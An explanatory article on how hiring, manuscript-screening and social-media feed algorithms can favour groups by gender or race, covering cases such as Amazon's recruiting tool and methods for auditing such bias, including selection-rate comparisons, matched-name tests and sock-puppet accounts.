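# Gender and racial bias in AI hiring, editorial and curation systems, and what audits reveal

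## What are bias, value judgements and audits in systems that select people?

A selection system is software that scores, ranks or filters people or their work, so that some advance or reach an audience and others do not. Employers use these systems to screen job applicants, scholarly publishers use them to sort manuscripts, and social media companies use them to choose which posts users see. Over 90% of US employers rely on algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). Developers usually build these systems from records of people's past choices, so a preference for men or for white applicants can pass from the records into the software. Researchers and regulators look for such preferences with audits, which are systematic tests of how a system's results differ between groups. Much of the disagreement over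 what audits find arises because people use the word "bias" for several different findings.

### From file to score to decision

Bommasani and colleagues obtained four years of records, from 2018 to 2022, for Pymetrics, a company that sold hiring software to large employers. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed, planning ability and willingness to take risks. A model built for each position turned their play into a score between 0 and 1. The software labelled applications that scored above 0.5 "recommend" and those that scored below it "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications received the "do not recommend" label, and recruiters were unlikely to open them because the average position drew 2,404 applications.

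AI tools now help screen scientific papers too. Many journals take submissions through ScholarOne Manuscripts, and its owner, Silverchair, has announced that editors who use it can get an AI-generated "journal fit" score for a submission. The score comes from Alchemist Review, a tool made by the company Hum, whose chief executive complains that editors spend half an hour on papers that deserve a sixty-second rejection. Hum also offers desk-reject recommendations, which advise editors to turn a paper down before any outside reviewer has read it. These descriptions come from the vendors and don't show how closely editors follow the advice.

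The third kind of system curates content. In January 2026 the social network X published the code that determines which posts appear in its For You feed, as PPC Land (2026) reported. The program collects posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. For each post, it predicts how likely the user is to reply, like, repost or click through to the author's profile, and how long the user will spend reading, according to a developer's analysis that PiunikaWeb (2026) summarised. It combines these predictions into a score for each post and orders the feed by score.

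All three kinds of system take in a file (a record of play, a manuscript or a post), give it a score, and then select by either a threshold or a ranking. Under a threshold, each file passes or fails on its own score. Under a ranking, a file with a respectable score is still not selected if enough others score higher. In both cases, a small shift in the score changes the outcome only for files near the cutoff.

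The program that scores applicants is built by a second program, which people often overlook. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) calls the first the "screener" and the second the "trainer". The trainer uses past data to build a screener whose scores best predict a chosen outcome, called the target. At pymetrics, the target was whether someone resembled a group of at least 50 people who already held the job, rather than random profiles from the company's database. At X, the target is engagement.

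The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Algorithmic Fairness* separates algorithms that allocate benefits and burdens from algorithms that provide information, such as search engines. Hiring software belongs to the first group. A feed informs its readers, but it also allocates an audience to the people who write the posts, so feeds belong in the same discussion as hiring software.

### Three meanings of bias

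The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines algorithmic bias broadly, to include outcomes that are discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate". At least three distinct findings fit that definition.

One kind of bias is unequal treatment, where the system gives different results for files that are identical except for a cue to gender or race. The standard way to detect it is a correspondence audit, in which a researcher submits files that differ only in the cue, usually the name, and compares the decisions.

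Bias can also mean unequal selection rates. A group's selection rate is the share of its applications, papers or posts that the system advances. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a reason for scrutiny. If the gap is also statistically significant, it counts as adverse impact.

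The remaining one is inaccurate representation, where a system portrays a group in a way that departs from the facts.

Pymetrics's hiring software could not treat applicants unequally in the sense just given, but it still recommended racial groups at different rates. Its models scored applicants' gameplay without using name, race or gender, so two applicants for the same position who played identically got the same score. Among applicants who stated their race, the software recommended 58.3% of white applications and 52.5% of Black ones, an impact ratio of about 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data.

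Presumably some features of how applicants play the games act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about race or gender without being either. The presence of proxies alone does not establish discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a gap in outcomes can come from the choice of target, the inputs, a badly fitted screening rule, or differences between the groups that arose long before anyone applied, for instance through worse schools. In the pymetrics case, it would help to know whether skill at the games predicts skill at the job. Bommasani and colleagues did not set out to measure that, so we cannot tell from their figures how much of the gap an employer could justify.

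The reverse case exists too. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave language models pairs of applicant profiles that were identical but for the name. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, advanced white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black-sounding ones. That is unequal treatment, and far too consistent to be chance. Yet the model said yes to about 91% of all profiles, so the impact ratio works out at roughly 0.98, and an auditor armed only with the four-fifths rule would have waved it through. (Newer models behave differently, often in the opposite direction.)

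A system can misrepresent people without selecting among them. In June 2024 Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under male and female names. The women it invented were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less relevant experience, although US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce. No real applicant was affected, but the distortion may not stay harmless. When the same model graded the résumés, it gave older applicants higher marks, and age helped men more than women.

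Age suits this kind of test because the results can be checked against official figures. There are no census figures on how competent women and men are at management, so someone has to choose another standard for judging whether a system underrates women as managers.

### Value judgements

Such a choice is a value judgement, a decision about what counts as merit, relevance or fairness that data alone cannot settle. Selection systems involve many value judgements, and the largest is usually the choice of target, which is what the software is built to predict. Suppose an employer wants software to find good salespeople and has it predict who will bring in the most revenue, an example from Kleinberg and colleagues. Revenue is easy to count, but by choosing it the employer has decided that a good salesperson is one who sells a lot this year, and that keeping customers or training colleagues matters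 less. The engineers at X made a comparable decision when they used predicted replies and reading time to measure relevance.

Defining fairness also requires such decisions. Nearly everyone accepts that like cases deserve like treatment, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this principle does not determine which similarities matter. In its example, airport security scans every bag even though some passengers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden, and fairness there seems to mean ignoring a real difference. In other settings, people think ignoring a real difference is unfair. The statistical measures that auditors use reflect this disagreement, and some of them cannot all be satisfied at once.

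An audit result always rests on a norm that the audit did not supply. The norm for unequal treatment is that a name should not affect an applicant's chances, which few would dispute. The norm for unequal selection rates is that groups should advance at similar rates unless there is a good reason otherwise, and people argue at length over what counts as a good reason. Kleinberg and colleagues see an advantage in software because it can quantify a conflict between two aims that a human committee would leave vague. For example, if admitting more minority students to a college would lower average first-year grades, an algorithm can estimate by how much, but someone must still decide whether to accept that tradeoff.

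### Testing a model and studying a system in use

Auditors work in two main ways, which readers of headlines tend to confuse. One is to experiment on models, as Gao and colleagues did. They took 6,007 real job postings, invented pairs of applicants who differed only in name, and instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no. Any systematic difference in the answers within pairs must therefore have been caused by the name. The experiment cannot establish what happens at a company, because no employer took part. A firm that gives the same model different instructions, or has a recruiter check its output, may get other results.

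Bommasani and colleagues studied a hiring system in use. The 4.2 million applications came from real people seeking work at 156 employers, and the system's recommendations influenced who got an interview, so the data come much closer to showing how such systems affect applicants in practice. But only about 40% of the applicants had stated their race, and real applicants differ in many ways at once, so a gap in selection rates is not enough to identify its cause. Such studies are also hard to carry out because vendors and employers hold the records and seldom share them.

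Both kinds of audit are easier than an inquiry into human decisions, because an auditor with access to the software can change a single feature of a file, run it again and see whether the result changes. A recruiter who has already read an application cannot read it afresh under another name, and may not know why she rejected it.

### The human baseline in hiring

Judging whether a selection system makes things worse requires a human baseline, a measure of how people decide on the same or comparable files. For a journal, this would be the record of decisions by human editors and reviewers. In hiring, the word "audit" was in use before the software existed. Economists used to send pairs of trained actors, one white and one Black or Hispanic, to real job interviews. The method had known weaknesses. No two people match in every respect, the actors knew the study's purpose and could adjust their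 behavior to suit it, and the expense kept samples small.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, used fictitious résumés instead of actors. In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. They picked distinctively white and distinctively Black first names from Massachusetts birth certificates and checked in a street survey that people read the names that way. They sent most employers two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one of each pair a Black-sounding name.

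Résumés with white-sounding names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with Black-sounding names. The callback gap, the difference between the two rates in percentage points, was 3.2 points, and white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. The researchers estimated that a white-sounding name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white-sounding names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black-sounding names, an increase too small to distinguish from chance.

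Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged the limits of their design. It measured callbacks rather than job offers, and it covered only jobs advertised in newspapers, though many people find work through acquaintances. A name also only suggests race, and it might suggest social class as well. They found little sign that class explained the result.

Two decades later Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a far larger version, sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They applied through the companies' own websites for up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job normally received four pairs of applications, and each pair had one Black-sounding and one white-sounding name. Within 30 days employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 23.0% of those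 with Black-sounding names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the lower rate.

Some of the drop from 50% to 9% may be progress, but Kline and colleagues are cautious about reading it that way. Their applicants heard back nearly three times as often as those in the earlier experiment, and the same gap in percentage points is a smaller percentage of a larger rate. Two other recent experiments found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, or 23% and 17% in relative terms. Very large firms may also discriminate less than small ones. The impact ratio is about 0.67 in the earlier experiment and 0.92 in Kline and colleagues' experiment. The large companies taken together would therefore pass the four-fifths rule, even though the experiment showed that the name affected who heard back.

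As with pymetrics, the combined figures hide a lot of variation. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, but some companies favoured women and others men, with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points between companies. Apparel stores tended to favour women, while wholesalers of durable goods tended to favour men, though somewhat less strongly.

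Only the older of these figures comes close to a human baseline. The résumés of 2001 and 2002 went to people, mostly by fax. The applications in the later experiment went through online portals, and Bommasani and colleagues think it likely that some of the 108 companies already screened with algorithms. Kline and colleagues doubt that screening software explains the differences between companies, because the gaps varied little with the outside firm that powered a company's hiring website. Even so, the 2.1 points measure what large employers did with whatever tools they had.

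## How does a selection system come to favour one group?

The decisions of recruiters and admissions staff serve as a baseline for judging selection software, and developers also train software on them. The oldest well-documented case of a biased selection system began with such training.

### Copying past decisions

Dr Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to do the initial selection of applicants, aiming to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how colleagues graded candidates and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. By 1982 it did all the initial selection. The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and applicants from racial minorities were less likely to get an interview,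 whatever their academic record. *A blot on the profession*, a British Medical Journal editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. A minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven (Hansard, 1988).

Franglen worked out the rules by hand and a modern trainer program does so automatically, but the logic is the same. If the target is whether a recruiter said yes, the model that best imitates recruiters, including their prejudices, scores highest. *A Blot on the Profession* describes the St George's program as "merely reflecting that already in the system".

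It does not follow that biased records always produce a model with the same bias. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a great deal depends on the target, the choice of which is itself a value judgement. Suppose managers are prejudiced against Black applicants, and a developer trains a model on how well the people they hired went on to perform. The managers saw things in interviews that no database holds. Because they set a higher bar for Black applicants, those they did hire were unusually strong on these unrecorded qualities. For any given résumé, then:

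predicted performance = average performance of everyone with that résumé + average unrecorded advantage of those hired

Prejudice raises the second term for Black employees. The model has no access to the interviews, so it attributes the advantage to Black applicants in general and rates them more highly than it would have if the managers had been fair. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. It disappears if the developer trains the model to predict the hiring decision itself, or counts everyone the managers rejected as a failure. It also depends on accurate performance records, which the developer won't have if supervisors underrate Black employees. The evidence is a mathematical proof and a simulation using New York police stops, so how often bias reversal happens in hiring is unknown.

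Some developers pay people to grade applicants, then train a model on the grades. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, had people in the US and India grade video interviews from Aspiring Minds, a company that sells automated assessments. They found that graders can differ systematically, so a model's preferences may depend partly on which graders the developer recruited.

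### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case in hiring is Amazon's recruiting tool, which Reuters described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on accounts from five people familiar with the project. In 2014, Amazon began building programs to review résumés and give candidates one to five stars. One of these sources said the company hoped for an engine that would take 100 résumés and pick the top five, whom Amazon would then hire.

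A team in Edinburgh built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location. They trained the models on résumés that the company had received over ten years, most of them from men, and taught each model to recognise some 50,000 terms. The models gave little weight to skills that most IT applicants listed, such as the ability to code in various languages. They favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

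By 2015 Amazon had realised that the system was not rating candidates for software developer and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. Engineers edited the programs to make them neutral to these terms, but could not rule out that the models would sort candidates in other, equally discriminatory ways.

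Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017 because executives had lost hope for the project. Besides the gender bias, the models often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and their results were almost random. People who describe the system as efficient but sexist tend to leave out these other failures.

Accounts of how Amazon used the tool differ. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires but never relied solely on them. Amazon said that the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations. One source said that Amazon kept a much-reduced version for tasks such as removing duplicate profiles, and another said that a new team was trying again with a focus on diversity.

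### Why deleting gender is not enough

A model can come to penalise a phrase like "women's chess club" even when the phrase makes no difference to a woman's chances with recruiters. In an invented example, a company receives 500 applications from men and 500 from women, and hires 20% of the men and 10% of the women. The phrase appears on 100 of the women's résumés and none of the men's, and recruiters hire 10% of the women whether or not they have it.

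| Résumés | Number | Hires | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 100 | 20% |
| Women without the phrase | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| Women with the phrase | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Everyone without the phrase | 900 | 140 | 15.6% |

An engineer now deletes names and gender from the data and trains a model to predict who gets hired. Résumés with the phrase led to a job 10% of the time, compared with 15.6% for the rest, so the model learns to give résumés with the phrase lower scores, even though it has no data on anyone's gender.

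One phrase reproduces only part of the gap. If the model used nothing else, its average score would be 15.6% for men and 14.4% for women, a gap of about one point, compared with the recruiters' ten. Ranking the candidates would have a harsher effect, because it would place all 100 women with the phrase below everyone else. Real résumés also contain many such clues, and each one lets the model reproduce a little more of the gap.

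Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, measured how much résumés reveal about gender, using 709,000 résumés sent to eight American IT firms. They paired men and women with similar skills, degrees and experience, then trained classifiers to tell the men's résumés from the women's. A classifier's score is the chance that it correctly identifies which is which when given one of each, so guessing scores 50%. A simple word-counting classifier scored 85% on complete résumés and 75% after the researchers removed names, gendered words such as "waitress", and hobbies. BigBird, a more capable language model, scored 82% on the same stripped text.

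Some of the words that gave away gender are predictable, such as "forklift" and "sergeant" for men and "ballet" and "receptionist" for women. Others are harder to justify removing because they can be relevant to the job. "Grace" and "hopper" both pointed to women, presumably because programmers list the Grace Hopper conference for women in computing. The researchers got BigBird down to 54% only after deleting the 40,000 most telling features. They did not retrain it on the stripped résumés, so a newly trained model might have found clues that this one had ignored.

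Classifiers can also infer gender from other kinds of text. In *Bias in Bios* (2019), they identified people's gender from their professional biographies with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy after the researchers had removed explicit gender indicators. In German, job titles themselves indicate gender (a businessman is a Kaufmann, a businesswoman a Kauffrau), so *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) rewrote such words into a shared neutral form before testing for subtler clues.

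A model that can infer gender won't necessarily use it. Wang, Saillet and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Study of the influence of a biased database*, using simulated hiring rounds of five candidates each. Every candidate had relevant qualities, traits open to discrimination, and features correlated with those traits. When the training data were biased and included the traits, a standard statistical model (logistic regression) used them and mostly ignored the correlated features. When the researchers deleted the traits, the model gave more weight to the correlated features. Where the correlation was weak, deletion still improved predictions by around 25% under the most severe bias. At a correlation of 0.8, which is rare in practice, it made almost no difference.

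### Skewed pools and discriminatory decisions

Dastin's report on the Amazon case does not establish that the company's recruiters discriminated against women, though many people take the case as proof that they did. Dastin says that most of the résumés came from men, but does not specify which outcome the models learned to predict. Parasurama and Sedoc attribute the result to biased hiring data. Rachel Goodman of the American Civil Liberties Union argues instead, in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, that the tool favoured résumés that looked like those of the existing workforce.

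The two accounts can lead to the same model. If the example is changed so that 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 15% of each, it hires 135 men and 15 women. One woman in five has the phrase, as before, so it appears on three of the 150 successful résumés, or 2%. Nothing in these applications would lead a model that predicts hiring to penalise the phrase, because applicants with and without it were hired at the same rate. But if the developer instead trains the model to distinguish the company's staff from a general sample of profiles, half of them women's, the phrase appears on 10% of the general profiles and only 2% of the staff's, so the model penalises it. Pymetrics, which sells game-based hiring tests, chose a target of this kind. The penalty looks just like the one in the first example, even though the company rejected nobody for being a woman.

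An investigator who had Amazon's complete hiring records would still face a version of this problem. Recruiters might have hired men at twice the rate of women out of prejudice, or because the men had more of some relevant experience that the records omit. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), crediting earlier work by Hardt and colleagues, states that situations with quite different social meanings can produce identical data, and then no test that uses only the data can tell them apart. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, conclude that settling the matter requires assumptions about how the data came about. So a biased model alone is weak evidence about the people who made the original decisions, and a correspondence audit of the recruiters would be much better evidence.

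### What language models absorb, and what later training adds

A language model can come to favour one group without being trained on hiring records. Developers first train it to predict text, a stage called pretraining, and it learns associations in that text. Parasurama and Sedoc cite a 2016 example of word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The embeddings associated "computer programmer" with "man" and "homemaker" with "woman". Software that matches résumés to job advertisements by comparing such embeddings could favour men when the advertisement uses masculine wording.

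After pretraining, developers train the model further on curated examples of good behaviour, a stage called post-training or alignment. Gao and colleagues found that newer models tend to favour Black-sounding and female names or show no gap. They suggest that post-training moved models away from pro-white patterns in the pretraining text.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten pairs of models before and after post-training. Each model chose between two candidates for the same job whose résumés stated their gender, race and disability status. Post-training increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%. These percentages are large because the initial advantages were small. The published coefficients imply that the odds of choosing a woman over an otherwise identical man rose from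 about 3% better than even to about 13%, and the corresponding figure for Black candidates rose from about 2% to 10%. The penalty for disabled candidates also grew, by 152%.

This supports Gao and colleagues on the influence of post-training but not on the models' initial bias, because the pretrained models already leaned very slightly towards women and Black candidates. The two experiments are not quite comparable. Gao and colleagues found a preference for white-sounding names in GPT-3.5-turbo, while this experiment stated race outright and used much newer pretrained models.

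The word "amplifies" may also overstate what post-training does to bias, because much of the increase may reflect models becoming able to do the task. Before post-training, the models barely responded to qualifications either, and near-random choices hide almost any preference. Post-training increased the weight on every qualification by 235% to 352%. Relative to qualifications, the weight on gender and race grew only modestly, and the disability penalty shrank.

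A plausible explanation for why disability fared differently is that the models' safety training less often argued for disabled people's equal standing. The evidence comes from the post-training data of Olmo-3, the only model family in the sample with fully open training data. Its 110,295 safety examples mention gender, race and disability at fairly similar rates (5.8%, 5.1% and 4.6%), but examples that argue for a group's equal standing are 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This evidence covers only three groups in one model family. Retraining Olmo-3 with more examples that argue for disabled people's equal standing would properly test the explanation.

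### Learning from clicks

Feeds learn what to show from their users' clicks. If people prefer posts by members of their own group, a feed that predicts clicks will reproduce that preference. The feed's bias may be stronger than users would endorse, because people click quickly, and snap choices tend to be more prejudiced than considered ones.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) asked 981 people to pick films recommended by strangers, whose randomly assigned names suggested a race and gender. People were more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, by 1.4 percentage points when they had plenty of time and 3.1 points when they were in a hurry. The researchers then trained one ranking algorithm on the hurried choices and another on the unhurried ones. The algorithm trained on hurried choices placed own-group recommendations 2.7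 positions higher than the others, while the one trained on unhurried choices placed them about one position higher.

In a second experiment, with 753 white men, participants showed no statistically significant preference for their own group at either speed, yet the algorithms still ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 and 1.9 positions higher. This is partly because ranking exaggerates small differences. If an algorithm predicts that 10% of users will click on one group's posts and 9.9% on another's, and the posts are otherwise alike, it puts every post by the first group above every post by the second.

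Agan and colleagues also had 662 American Facebook users share their screens and rate how much they wanted to see each post. Among posts that users wanted to see equally, the News Feed ranked those by friends of the user's own race 1.19 positions higher. Facebook's friend suggestions, which draw on slower decisions, showed no detectable gap. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that the speed of users' decisions matters. For a smaller group of 104 users, the researchers also recorded recent activity. Own-race friends wrote 44.7% of the ten posts that these users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten that they had reacted to or commented on. If Facebook trains on those reactions, the data for the next version of the feed will be more skewed towards own-race friends than users' stated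 preferences are.

A language model can skew a feed without learning from anyone's clicks. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026) had three models repeatedly choose ten posts from sets of 100, drawn from posts by 1,000 people whose demographic details the researchers knew. Given only the text, the models strongly preferred posts about news and social issues. These made up 48.7% of posts by authors aged 65 and over but 15.3% of posts by those aged 18 to 24, so topic acted as a proxy for age and the oldest authors gained visibility. Adding likes, retweets and follower counts generally increased the existing skews. Telling the models each author's gender, race and age as well changed little.

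## How is a bias audit carried out?

To find out whether a selection system favours one group, auditors mainly compare selection rates in real records, submit matched files, probe a platform with test accounts, or examine the model's internal workings. Each method requires different access and measures something slightly different, so a system can pass one audit and fail another.

### Comparing selection rates in real records

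The auditor starts with a list of real applications that gives the position, the applicant's group and the system's decision for each one. From this list, she calculates each group's selection rate for each position. She then uses the impact ratio to measure the gap between the groups' rates, and a two-sample z-test to measure how easily chance could have produced it.

Suppose a system selects 300 of 1,000 men and 176 of 800 women. The selection rates are 30% and 22%, so:

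impact ratio = 22% ÷ 30% = 0.73

This is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. For the z-test, the auditor pools the two groups and finds that the system selected 476 of 1,800 people, or 26.4%. She then divides the gap by the typical size of the gaps that chance would produce if everyone had that same 26.4% chance:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

z = (0.30 − 0.22) ÷ √[0.264 × 0.736 × (1/1,000 + 1/800)] = 0.08 ÷ 0.0209 ≈ 3.8

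Here p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and p is the pooled rate. By chance alone, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 5% of the time, and Bommasani and colleagues use 1.96 as their cutoff. The example crosses both thresholds, so it counts as adverse impact.

The impact ratio and z can each mislead without the other. If only 100 men and 50 women had applied, the same rates would give the same ratio of 0.73, but z would be about 1.0 and the gap could easily be due to chance. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the four-fifths rule takes no account of sampling error. In very large samples, z can be high even when the gap is small. With 100,000 applicants in each group and rates of 30% and 29%, z is 4.9, although the impact ratio is 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold.

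This method needs the cooperation of an employer or vendor. Pymetrics cooperated with Bommasani and colleagues under an agreement that protected company secrets but gave the company no veto over the research. The researchers tested each position separately, since pooling positions can hide disparities, and left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They expect that the missing data led them to underestimate adverse impact.

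The result can also depend on the pass mark. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, had GPT-3.5 rate 801 real applicants for teaching jobs in Texas on a scale of 1 to 5. With a pass mark of 5, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. With a pass mark of 4 they passed less often, and with 3 the groups' pass rates were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, and even exact ones could not have shown whether a gap came from the model or from the applicants' qualifications.

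### Submitting matched files

A correspondence audit removes that ambiguity by giving the system files that differ only in a cue to race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues then ran one on the same 801 applications. They removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife, then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. They assigned each version a college at random from three broadly similar Texas universities. From a sample of North Carolina's voter file, they chose the 20 names for each group that most strongly predicted race and gender.

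They then checked that the cue worked by asking the models to state each applicant's race and gender. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Without this step, an auditor who finds no gap can't tell whether the model is unbiased or failed to detect the cue.

The auditor then submits every version with the same instructions and compares the decisions within each set. Morla and colleagues send each version in a separate request so that two versions never appear side by side, though some models still detect the test.

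McNemar's test is the standard calculation for paired yes-or-no decisions. Gao and colleagues published the counts for GPT-3.5-turbo, which judged 24,024 pairs of profiles. In 953 pairs it advanced only the profile with the white-sounding name, and in 443 only the one with the Black-sounding name. In the other 22,628 pairs it gave both profiles the same answer.

Those equal pairs carry no information about which group the model favours. A pair in which both profiles advance adds one to each group's total, and a pair in which neither advances adds nothing to either. When the auditor subtracts one total from the other, they cancel out:

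gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 510 ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

The equal pairs matter only as part of the denominator, where they show how rarely the name changed the decision.

McNemar's test therefore looks only at the 1,396 unequal pairs. If names made no difference, each of these would be like a coin toss, and about 698 should fall on each side. Writing b and c for the two counts:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186

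Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is extremely unlikely to produce 186. Subtracting 1 makes a small correction for approximating whole-number counts with a smooth curve. Pairing also makes the test more sensitive because it removes the variation between jobs and between candidates. If an auditor treated the same answers as coming from two unrelated groups, z would be about 8, and z squared, the figure comparable to 186, would be only about 66.

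Gao and colleagues used four pairs for each job posting. A model's four answers about one posting are likely to resemble each other, so the 24,024 pairs provide less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would. To allow for this, they resampled the postings at random 2,000 times, keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

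Many selection systems rank applicants instead of answering yes or no, so the auditor has to decide what to compare. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, describe a procedure developed largely at the staffing company ManpowerGroup. It uses nine measures, including how many places a file moves when its demographic cue changes and whether it stays on the shortlist. The test files include candidates who don't fit the job, so the audit can also catch a cue that raises an unqualified candidate's rank. In a trial with 100 base candidates, most measures were within tolerance, but a measure of rank stability and one of ranking quality gave borderline warnings. One warning concerned the neutral files, which had no demographic cue, so a warning from this procedure is not in itself evidence of bias.

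Anyone who can submit files and see the decisions can run a correspondence audit, and Morla and colleagues put the cost of their tests at under ten dollars per model. But a name swap detects only a response to the name. Gaebler and colleagues point out that a system that deletes names and pronouns before scoring would pass this test, even if it penalised women through proxies. When they hid these details in the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed.

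### What a name signals

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) says a name "rarely points to one clean attribute". In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) say they added other cues because a name can also suggest education, income and citizenship. A model that marks down a Hispanic name might be reacting to ethnicity, or to a guess that the applicant is an immigrant.

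Social class is especially hard to separate from race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) cites research by S. Michael Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a racial group if it is common among that group's highly educated mothers than if it is common among its less educated mothers. So an auditor who picks the most recognisably Black names will tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer background. When Morla and colleagues asked a model what the names they used conveyed, the social status it described varied with race.

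Auditors can reduce the problem but not remove it. Using many names helps, because no single name can then drive the result. Keita and colleagues used at least 670 full names per group. Morla and colleagues used five, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a group from the effect of its particular names. Auditors can also drop each name in turn and see whether the result changes. Neither step helps if nearly all the names for one group suggest a lower social class.

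Adding more cues makes an applicant's identity clearer, but makes it harder to tell which cue caused a difference in results. Keita and colleagues gave each résumé a name, a title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Men's versions got higher salary estimates, but the descriptive words alone might have caused the gap. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment on 300 résumés in which they varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where they could detect an effect of the name, title and pronouns, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

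The choice of demographic cue can even change which group a model appears to favour. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signalling the user's race by name, dialect, earlier conversation or an explicit label. When GPT-5.2 answered legal questions, it appeared to favour Black users with some cues and disfavour them with others.

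They also measured how each racial cue shifted a model's answers compared with a prompt that had no cue. The shifts for Black and white users were almost identical under the same cue, with a correlation of 0.98, while the correlation for the same group under different cues was only 0.66. The way the researchers signalled race therefore affected the answers more than which race they signalled. The prompts asked for advice, and results may differ for hiring decisions, but this is a good reason to describe a name audit as a test of responses to names.

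### Probing a platform from outside

Social media companies seldom share their records, and a personalised feed shows each user something different. Auditors get round this by creating users of their own, which they call sock puppets. They set up accounts that match in every respect but one, give each account a history, and record what the platform recommends. (They can skip this when a feed is open to everyone. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months without any test accounts.)

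*Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) describes the steps for a study of politics. The researchers created 25 accounts for imaginary users aged 22 to 25 and assigned each a political leaning. They trained the accounts on left-leaning or right-leaning channels, which they had matched by type and number of followers. Before going further, they checked that each account's recommendations reflected its intended leaning. This check serves the same purpose as asking a model to identify the race and gender a name suggests. They also had to collect the recommendations without playing the videos, because TikTok could count each play as a sign of interest.

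*Gender Bias in YouTube Exposure* (2026) applies the same approach to gender, comparing the political content that YouTube recommends to male-coded and female-coded accounts. For *Empire Amplifier* (2026), a study of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, researchers used machines inside the country and ran each account in an isolated browser to keep the accounts separate. They used each account only once so that earlier viewing could not influence later recommendations.

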